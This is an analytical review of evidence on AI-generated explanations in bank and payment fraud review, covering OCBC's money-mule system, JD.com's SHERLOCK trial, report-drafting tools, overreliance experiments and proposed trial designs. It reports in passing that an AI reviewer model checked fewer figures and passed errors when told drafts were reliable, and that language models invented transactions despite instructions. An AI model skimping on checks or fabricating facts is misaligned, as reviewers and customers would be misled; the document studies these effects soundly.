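A bank could test one kind of overreliance without knowing who is guilty. It could take closed cases and insert a false statement into some of the narratives, such as a mention of a transfer that the account records show never happened. Investigators would review these cases in a training system, and the bank would count how many noticed the error. If investigators also rated each narrative, the bank could see whether they rated the altered ones lower.

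## Evidence from systems in use at banks and payment companies

Companies that have put explanations in front of their analysts report faster reviews and more confirmed cases. These reports describe real work under pressure, which no experiment fully reproduces. But none of the companies described here has published an independent check of whether its analysts' live decisions were right, so overreliance could have increased even where reviews got faster or confirmed cases rose.

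### The money-mule system at OCBC

Zhang and colleagues report on one month of live use at OCBC, with three full-time analysts. They compare the new system with the bank's existing rules, which produced five separate reports of suspicious customers. Their main measure is yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as mules.

| | Existing rules | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
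| Yield | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules a month (alerts × yield) | 129 | 269 |
| Customers cleared a month | 82 | 33 |

On these figures, the analysts confirmed more than twice as many mules and cleared fewer than half as many customers. The paper also claims a "60% incremental adverse detection beyond existing review workflows", but doesn't define this figure. It may mean that 60% of the confirmed mules (about 161 of the 269) had not come up in any of the bank's other reviews, but that is a guess. The figure can't be the rise in confirmed mules, which is 109%. Elsewhere the paper says analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks in December 2025 and confirmed 89% of them. That would make 356 confirmed mules in a month, and the paper does not explain the difference.

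The bank changed the model, the queue of alerts and the explanation at once. The old rules mostly checked one field at a time, while the new model combines 280. A better model would raise the yield even if analysts saw no explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in yield to the model. They credit the narratives with getting analysts to adopt the system, because the analysts had found the earlier SHAP charts slow to read.

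The analysts also said in feedback sessions that the narratives helped them form a first hypothesis about an alert faster, but the paper reports no timings. Some of their other comments suggest a real benefit. The narratives drew attention to warning signs outside the transactions that the team did not usually monitor, so they may have given analysts facts they would not have looked up. They also helped analysts pick out risky accounts that had not yet moved much money. The team could watch these accounts for a few weeks, and the analysts said many of them later showed suspicious activity. The paper doesn't give a count of those accounts, which would be useful evidence because a customer's later behaviour doesn't depend on how persuasive the narrative was.

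Evaluators rated the narratives for only 20 alerts, all for confirmed mules, so the ratings can't show whether a narrative about an innocent customer would be less convincing. The language model the bank chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness. All three models the bank tried sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

There is some reason to think it would not be. The bank asks the language model for suspicious patterns and red flags that explain the score, but does not ask it for reasons to doubt the score. One of the two narratives printed in the paper describes a customer who has "been around" for over 32 years, and suggests that this could point to the use of established accounts for crime. Many analysts would find a long history reassuring. The language model could also have confused the length of the relationship with the customer's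 age, which is the most influential field in the scoring model. The analyst confirmed that alert. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that narratives may influence analysts' judgement, and the bank relies on its instructions to the language model and on periodic human review to limit the risk.

### How yield can rise without catching more mules

Yield depends on the analysts' verdicts as well as on the alerts. If *p* is the share of alerts that concern real mules, *h* is the share of those mules that analysts confirm, and *f* is the share of innocent customers that they wrongly confirm, then

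$$\text{yield}=p\,h+(1-p)\,f$$

A better model raises *p*. A narrative that helps analysts recognise mules raises *h*. But a narrative that talks them into confirming innocent customers raises *f*, and this increases the yield too. In this invented example, only *f* changes:

| | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Real mules among them | 60 | 60 |
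| Mules confirmed | 54 | 54 |
| Innocent customers confirmed | 6 | 26 |
| **Yield** | **60%** | **80%** |

The bank would report a yield 20 points higher, but it would have caught the same 54 mules and wrongly treated 20 more customers as criminals.

This probably doesn't explain the whole rise at OCBC. If 61% of the new alerts concerned real mules, the same share as analysts had confirmed under the old rules, a yield of 89% would require analysts to confirm every mule and 72% of the innocent customers. A smaller effect is more plausible. If 80% of the new alerts concerned real mules, the same calculation has analysts wrongly confirming 45% of the innocent customers. The bank would still have found about 242 mules in the month, nearly twice as many as before. So the new model probably finds many more mules, but we can't tell from the yield whether the narratives made the analysts' verdicts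 better or worse.

The same problem affects the paper's evidence that the model's scores are accurate. Among 102 reviewed cases with scores around 0.97, analysts confirmed close to 97%. A well-calibrated model would produce this result, but so would analysts who confirm almost every alert once they learn that the customer is in the riskiest 1%. At the start of the second narrative, for example, the case is described as "very high risk" and its percentile is given as 99.44. To separate the two explanations, the bank would need verdicts from people who had not seen the score or the narrative.

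### When the analysts' verdicts train the model

OCBC feeds confirmed cases back into its watchlist and its training data. The original training data contained 1,680 records of mules, and at 269 confirmed cases a month, the new system would produce about as many in six months. If the bank used them all, roughly half of its examples of mules would then have been confirmed by analysts who had first read the model's reasons.

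If the narratives lead analysts to wrongly confirm a few innocent older customers as mules each month, the next version of the model, trained on those verdicts, would give older customers higher scores. Analysts would then review more of them, with age again listed among the reasons. The current model already flags older customers disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. That could be true, but verdicts influenced by the model can't confirm it.

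Errors can also spread from one customer to another. One of the model's fields is how many of a customer's connections have had a suspicious transaction report filed about them. If an analyst wrongly confirms a shopkeeper as a mule and the bank files a report, the shopkeeper's relatives and suppliers may get higher scores.

The model also learns little about the mules it misses. To bring the training data closer to a realistic mix, the bank added customers whom nobody had reviewed and labelled them all as innocent. If any were undetected mules, the model learns to ignore similar customers. The reported recall of 82% doesn't measure how often this happens, because the bank calculated it only from cases that analysts had reviewed.

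### A randomised comparison at JD.com

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that is closer to an experiment. It describes a language-model system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that reviews suspicious cases, such as bulk purchases by possible resellers, and writes out its reasoning for the company's risk experts. The system looks up past cases, the company's jargon and innocent explanations for odd behaviour before giving a verdict. JD.com sent 80% of live cases at random to the new system and 20% to the old one. The old system also gave reasons, in standard sentences built from its most important fields, so both groups of experts had an explanation.

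The company had earlier tested both systems on 1,000 expert-labelled cases. The last two rows give the results, and SHERLOCK's depend on which of two language models it used.

| | Old system, standard sentences | SHERLOCK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean review time | 15.24 min | 3.13 min |
| Time within which experts finished 95% of cases | 45.10 min | 8.50 min |
| Expert acceptance rate | 31% | 82% |
| Malicious cases caught by the system (1,000-case test) | 82% | 84–86% |
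| Harmless cases wrongly flagged by the system (1,000-case test) | 4% | 10–15% |

The saving in time is very large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that easier cases explain it. The paper also reports that experts reviewed 4,600 cases a day instead of 945, but this adds little evidence. Multiplying each figure by its mean review time gives exactly 240 hours of work, so somebody probably calculated both from the review times and a fixed number of staff.

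The acceptance rate is the closest any of these deployments comes to a published override rate. Experts rejected 18% of the new system's analyses. Acceptance rose from 31% with the old system to 82% with the new one, though the old system's verdicts were about as accurate in the 1,000-case test and it wrongly flagged fewer harmless cases. The experts were probably judging the written analysis as much as the verdict, and they had good reason to reject a list of uninformative standard sentences even when the verdict was correct. The higher acceptance rate therefore shows that they preferred the new text, much as the investigators' ratings did in the laundering studies, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions with it.

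Nobody checked the experts' final decisions in the live test. They may have been faster because the new system had gathered and organised the evidence, or because they stopped looking for evidence themselves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time savings are meaningless until someone has also counted the errors that get through, and proposes a figure that combines the two:

$$\text{break-even cost of an error}=\frac{\text{minutes saved per case}}{\text{extra errors per case}}$$

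JD.com saved about 12 minutes per case, or 20 hours per 100 cases. If the new system led to two extra wrong decisions in every 100 cases, it would still save time overall if correcting each one took less than about ten hours. With five extra errors, the limit would be about four hours. Corrections may well take far less time than that, but the company can't know whether it saves time overall until it counts the errors.

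Lijo also tested how trust affects checking, using an AI model in place of a human reviewer. The reviewer model checked briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true error rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. People may behave differently, but a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much would always look more efficient if only time were measured.

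JD.com also uses acceptance to decide when to retrain. When the seven-day average falls by 5%, the system starts a new round of training on the experts' corrections. Over 90 days, acceptance rose to 86% after the first round and 87% after the second. The system may have improved, or the experts may have got used to agreeing with it. Acceptance also fell twice during that period, which Lu and colleagues attribute to fraudsters changing tactics, so the experts had not stopped noticing problems altogether. But if experts gradually became less critical, acceptance would stay high, and the company would have fewer corrections to train on and could not detect the problem from acceptance alone.

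### Drafts of suspicious activity reports

*Co-Investigator AI* claims a 61% time saving and 70% completeness for its drafts. Both figures come from investigators' ratings, not from timed work. The paper reports no control group and no count of errors in the drafts, before or after editing.

That count matters because checking and correcting drafts can cancel out the time they save. The developers found this when, before building their system of specialised agents, they tried giving case data directly to general language models. The drafts were good for simple cases, but in complex ones they contained invented transactions and contacts, even when the developers had instructed the models not to add anything. The finished system has an agent that compares each draft with the original records. A bank would want to know how many mistakes this agent misses, but the paper doesn't report it.

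Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), lets banks try out generative AI in a test environment. A newspaper article, The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, reports that the first tests cut the time to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30% to 80%. The covering letter from HKMA (2025) describes the tests as technical trials, so this range may not reflect the time investigators save in ordinary work.

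In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) suggest an even larger saving: a prototype they built with a Danish financial technology company could reduce the effort per report by more than 98%. The figure compares an industry estimate of 1.98 hours of an analyst's time with less than a minute of the software's time. It leaves out the time a person spends checking the result. If an analyst spent 20 minutes on that, the saving would be about 82%, but nobody has measured how long the checking takes. The researchers describe their estimates as illustrative and needing field testing.

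### Few companies publish what happens to decisions

HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) also includes case studies from four banks, which HKMA does not name in the text. HKMA reports that one global bank reduced false positives by 60%, detected two to four times as much suspicious activity, and investigated cases about 50% faster. It doesn't explain how the bank measured these results or how much of the improvement came from a better model.

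Another bank uses generative AI to summarise the signs that a company account may be laundering money. Its model rated as high risk 42% of customers whom the old rules had rated as medium risk. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% because of concerns about financial crime. Ending a relationship is a more serious step than ticking a box, so this is somewhat stronger evidence than a yield. But it still relies on the bank's own judgement, and some honest businesses may have lost their accounts. HKMA tells banks that they must be able to explain how they manage over-reliance on AI, but none of its four case studies reports measuring it.

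*CASE* (2025) describes a chatbot that interviews users of a digital payment service about possible scams. Across 3,000 live conversations, the software's conclusion about whether the user had been scammed matched human reviewers' labels 83.8% of the time. This comparison measures how reliable the software's summaries are, but not whether a reviewer who reads the summary first would notice its errors.

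Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three included evidence from human reviewers or users. Gabani found that claims about helping reviewers rest on how well the model handles individual cases, and that controlled comparisons of reviewers' results are missing. Basic facts about analysts' work are also scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, found no public source for how long an analyst takes to review an alert and assumed a median of six minutes. It also had to assume how often analysts catch each type of fraud.

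### A trial that would fit live work

A bank could test whether explanations help analysts during its normal work. It would need to show explanations on some alerts and not others, have colleagues review a sample of the decisions without seeing what the first analyst decided, and include some cases with known answers.

For each new alert, software would decide at random whether the analyst sees the narrative. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the score and the case data. The bank could still generate and store every narrative, so that auditors have their record of the model's reasons, but hide half the narratives until the analyst had reached a verdict. The software would log the time spent on each alert, including any time spent if someone reopened the case.

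Analysts may apply what they learn from the narratives to alerts that have none, which would make the narratives' effect look smaller than it is. Switching narratives on and off for whole weeks could reduce this problem, but a busy week or a new scam could then distort the comparison. Random assignment by alert is probably better for a first trial, as long as the bank remembers that the result may understate the effect.

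The bank could detect a difference in yield quickly. If narratives raised yield from 80% to 90%, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 200 alerts in each group, or less than six weeks of OCBC's volume. But as the mule example shows, the bank wouldn't know whether the change was an improvement. To find out, it would need a second verdict from a colleague who sees the full case data but not the score, the narrative or the first analyst's decision. The sample should include alerts that analysts cleared as well as those they confirmed. It should also include a few customers whom the model never flagged, since reviewing them is the only way to find the mules that everyone missed.

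Second review finds mistakes slowly. Suppose that narratives double the share of innocent customers whom analysts wrongly confirm, from 20% to 40%. The bank would need about 80 innocent customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If about one alert in nine concerns an innocent customer, a weekly sample of 25 alerts would include only about three of them, and collecting 160 would take about a year. Even if 100 checked decisions contained no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by a standard rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts.

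Planted cases would speed this up. The bank could take old cases that later events settled, such as one followed by a police seizure order or one where unusual payments turned out to be the sale of a house, change the names and dates, and add the cases to the queue. The most useful are those of innocent customers to whom the model gave a high score, because they show directly whether a persuasive narrative leads analysts to follow a wrong score. The bank wouldn't need to invent misleading narratives, because language models can argue persuasively for a wrong verdict, as the agent that Sharma tested did. If it planted ten of these innocent customers a week, a tenth of OCBC's capacity, the bank would have its 160 in 16 weeks. It should tell the analysts that some cases are planted, but not which ones, and it would have to stop those files before anyone froze an account or sent a report.

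Banks can run studies of this kind with their own staff. Bagashvili's master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), describes one with 52 anti-money-laundering employees at a bank in Georgia. Each did four tasks, such as reviewing a contract in Slovak or checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Half the employees had a chatbot for the first and third tasks, and the other half had it for the second and fourth. The study recorded time, accuracy and the number of corrections. It tested help with documents, not explanations of a score, but a bank could use the same design with old alerts whose outcomes are known.

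With only three analysts, OCBC would learn mainly about those three. It could repeat the trial as the team changed, or run it jointly with other banks. It should also keep the planted cases out of its training data and, where a case has verdicts from both a first analyst and a second reviewer, train on the second reviewer's. Those verdicts can be wrong too, but the model's text would not have caused the errors.

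## Anchoring, overreliance and their remedies in other fields

The main experiments with fraud analysts showed them a score but did not recommend approving or declining, so they did not directly measure anchoring on a suggested decision. Researchers have measured anchoring and overreliance in other fields, mostly with online workers. Wrong suggestions misled many people who would otherwise have decided correctly, and adding an explanation seldom prevented this. Several remedies made people reject more wrong suggestions, but most took extra time or made people reject more correct suggestions too.

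### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories, as fraud analysts do, and gave more weight to the more precise studies. The comparison most relevant to a bank, with 7,706 participants, was between AI suggestions with and without explanations. Adding explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about 0.9 percentage points if participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points. Compared with no help, suggestions with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, or about 5 points on the same assumption, so most of the benefit came from the suggestions.

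Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which could come from problems such as poorly documented random assignment or dropping participants after the experiment had begun. The gain was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Without the four high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.06).

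The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.49). A single experiment can suggest a clearer difference. In the study of income judgements that Kenny and colleagues adapted for language models, similar cases were the only explanations that improved people's overall performance, both on incomes and on a second task with text.

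Haag pooled only accuracy, so the average would not show changes in overreliance or speed. The analysis also excluded experiments in which the same people saw several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. All three experiments with fraud analysts have that design.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied a stricter test by asking whether people working with an AI outperform the better of the two working alone. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, but 0.64 better than people alone. Explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations were separate from those without and may differ from them in many other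 ways.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. In the same experiment, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. The retailer's analysts may be in this stronger position, since they lost less money than the fraud model alone on the same payments, though they had the model's score to help them.

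The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI and find the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That doesn't show what an explanation adds to a suggestion, because the comparison is with people who had no AI, and the experiments with explanations may also have used better models. The researchers call the result exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

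### How far a wrong suggestion pulls people

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) measured anchoring by comparing people who saw a model's prediction with people who didn't. The study's 479 online workers predicted whether school students would pass a class. They first practised on 15 students. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate, but it was right on only 60% of the students in the test. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, workers who didn't see its prediction were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% in the groups that did.

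This effect did not show in overall accuracy, which was between 61.0% and 61.9% in every group because the correct predictions helped about as much as the wrong ones hurt. The researchers had overstated the model's accuracy to induce anchoring, so the effect may be smaller when people have a realistic idea of how good a model is.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 47 workers, tested whether more time reduces anchoring. The researchers reversed the model's correct prediction in eight of 36 cases and gave workers 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the model on about 10% of the other cases however long they had, so the extra time seems to have helped them find errors without making them more sceptical of the model overall. The estimate is imprecise because there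 were so few workers, and the true gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

These workers saw predictions without reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested what reasons add. Online workers, about 100 for each version of the screen, judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to an unaided person's, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who had the AI saw its suggestion and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

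Explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, workers were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the suggested answer made workers more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

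The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot. The workers learned after every review whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's obvious errors and rely on it less.

### Explanations that expose the error

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI partly by choice, when checking a suggestion takes more effort than it seems worth. An explanation should then reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong,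 the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide) but not in the two smaller sizes. The paper doesn't give a unit for its estimates, but they appear to be log odds ratios. If so, the path would cut a typical person's overreliance in the largest mazes from, say, 50% to about 15%.

The effect depended on the form of the explanation. A second group got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") and followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, from 50% to about 28% on the same reading of the estimates.

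These results support Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify, but nothing in a feature attribution reveals a wrong answer as plainly as a line through a wall does. The closest equivalent for an investigator might be an automatic check of each narrative against the account records, like the one in *Co-Investigator AI*. It could expose an invented transfer, but not a false suspicion based on true facts.

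Pictures may be easier to check than lists of fields. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, improved the decisions of domain experts in real job tasks. An expert can look at a marked spot and judge whether something is wrong there.

### Language-model narratives, lenders and auditors

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that resembles alert review in some ways. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a narrative explaining it. The narratives made evaluators rely more on the recommendations instead of strengthening their own judgement.

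iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the effect was particularly strong for recommendations to reject a proposal. Because some of those recommendations were wrong, the evaluators turned down substantially more good proposals. If fraud analysts reacted the same way, they would follow "decline" recommendations more readily than "approve" ones and wrongly decline more honest customers.

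Sharma asks researchers to study reliance on a model's explanation separately from reliance on its output, which Lane and colleagues' three groups made possible.

Explanations can also have opposing effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them feature-based explanations. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes abandoned correct judgements more often. The researchers assigned explanations at random but could not assign attitudes, so the evidence that the attitudes caused the mistakes is weaker.

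The result about responsibility may matter for money-laundering cases. Banks hold investigators accountable for closing an alert or filing a report, and those who feel that responsibility may be less inclined to leave the decision to the software.

In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Fraud analysts at the retailer valued explanations that brought no measurable gain, so people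 can either overestimate or underestimate how useful an explanation is.

Financial professionals may also reject advice that would have helped them. Yamoah (2026) describes a study in which highly experienced auditors reacted against AI-supported advice and attributes this to a threat to their professional identity. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found that underreliance was more common than overreliance across many systems. A bank that only tries to make its analysts more sceptical could therefore make their decisions worse.

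### What the remedies cost

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three remedies that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The analysis covers 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion and explanation, or wait 30 seconds for them. The three remedies did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled their results.

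| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With one of the remedies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is not in the paper but is calculated from the first two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Overreliance fell by 16 points with the remedies, but underreliance seems to have risen by about 5. Because correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, the rise in underreliance cancelled most of the gain from lower overreliance. Even with a remedy, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its suggestion.

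The paper doesn't report how long decisions took, but the remedies would take different amounts of time. Asking for a judgement first adds a decision to every case, and a second one when the analyst and the model disagree. Analysts also form their first view without the score, so they would lose some of its benefit if it helps them see quickly which cases deserve attention.

Showing the explanation only on request probably takes the least time, but it depends on analysts asking for it when it would help, and Chan's participants often didn't. A bank could log the requests and compare decisions made with and without the explanation. However, analysts would probably ask more often about hard cases, which would make explanations look worse than they are.

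The retailer's analysts spent about 38 seconds on a payment when they had the score. If a 30-second wait added its full length to that, they would get through 53 payments an hour instead of 95. The slowdown would be much smaller if they used the wait to read the order history, which is its purpose, but they might look at something else.

To focus workers' time where it would help most, Rastogi and colleagues gave them 25 seconds on cases where the model was unsure and 10 seconds where it was confident. The average time per case was the same as for workers who had 17.5 seconds on every case. Varying the time did little by itself, and workers seemed to become more suspicious of the model even where it was confident. When the researchers also labelled each case as low or high confidence, workers correctly judged 43.8% of the low-confidence cases that the model got wrong, compared with 37.5%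 without the label. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Another remedy is to show evidence against the suggestion. Bansal and colleagues tested screens that highlighted the best evidence for each of the two most likely answers. One version did this only when the AI's confidence was low. Workers agreed with the AI less often in those cases, which reduced overreliance when it was wrong but risked more underreliance when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly on any task. The researchers point out that a person who doubts a suggestion still has to find the right answer. Fewer workers found the two-sided explanations useful, and the researchers did not report the extra reading time.

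The retailer's screen already did something similar by listing, in green, entries that lowered the score. The remedy would be a bigger change at OCBC, which asks the language model only for patterns that explain suspicion. The narrative could also state the best innocent explanation, such as the sale of a house. That might stop an investigator from wrongly confirming suspicion of an innocent customer, but it might also supply an excuse for a money mule.

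Training with feedback is the hardest remedy to assess, because none of these experiments compared people who got it with people who didn't. The title of *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes this gap. Haag's meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after making a decision, to help them learn for the next one.

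Comments from workers in Bansal and colleagues' study suggest how feedback can go wrong. One stopped listening to the AI after it led to two mistakes. Another made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time. Both changed how much they relied on it overall, but neither learned to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. An analyst would need to learn something more specific, for example that a new shipping address on an old account is usually harmless. That takes many cases with known outcomes, so a bank would probably have to use old ones, which would take analysts away from live alerts.

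### Carrying the results over to fraud work

Most of these experiments used online workers, who may be a poor guide to experts. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, such workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Fraud analysts know the typical false alarms and have more to lose from a careless decision. But *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the innovation study, found that the AI's reasons influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. Analysts therefore seem likely to over-rely on AI too, although the size of the effect could be quite different.

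The experiments were also short. The online studies typically took 13 to 30 minutes, whereas an analyst may review hundreds of payments in a day. Over a full day, people could get better at recognising a model's mistakes, or they could stop looking. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) argues that time pressure should make anchoring worse, because people stop adjusting their first impression too early. The experiment that allowed 10 to 25 seconds per case fits that argument, but it can't show what happens late in a shift. A remedy that works because it is unfamiliar could also wear off. After a thousand payments, an analyst who has to enter a first judgement might click "approve" only to see the model's score.

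The value of a remedy depends on how rare fraud is and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a system suggests whether to approve or decline each of 100 payments of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. It suggests approving 80, including 6 of the frauds, and declining 20, including the other 9. It is right on 83 payments, about as often as the AI in most of these experiments. Suppose also that a remedy raises the share of wrong suggestions that analysts reject by 16 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 5, as in the meal experiment. A missed fraud costs $300 and a wrongly declined payment $80, as in the repeat at the retailer.

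| Suggestion | Gain from rejecting more wrong suggestions | Loss from rejecting more correct suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve (74 good, 6 frauds) | $288 | $296 |
| Decline (11 good, 9 frauds) | $141 | $135 |
| **Total** | **$429** | **$431** |

The remedy would substantially reduce overreliance but save the retailer no money, even before counting the analysts' extra time. Most suggestions to approve are correct when fraud is uncommon, so a small rise in underreliance affects many honest customers. The remedy would work better if thieves mostly placed large orders, or if analysts could tell which suggestions to reject. Before adopting a remedy, a bank should therefore count overreliance and underreliance separately for "approve" and "decline" suggestions, and weight each error by its cost.

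The choice of cases also matters. Analysts at the retailer see payments the model is unsure about. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, the model was right on about half of its low-confidence cases, yet its prediction led people away from correct answers. A suggested disposition in the retailer's review band could do the same by making an inconclusive score look like a verdict. Showing only the score and stating that it is inconclusive seems safer, although nobody has compared the two displays with fraud analysts.

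Laundering investigators at a bank like OCBC have the opposite problem, because they see customers about whom the model is confident. In the same experiment, when the model was confident and wrong, people who never saw its prediction were right only 29.8% of the time. Most of them made the same mistake on their own, so asking for their judgement first could not have prevented it. Investigators have more time and can look beyond the model's data, for instance by asking the customer where the money came from. To catch confident errors, they probably need such information more than a change in the order in which the screen presents things.
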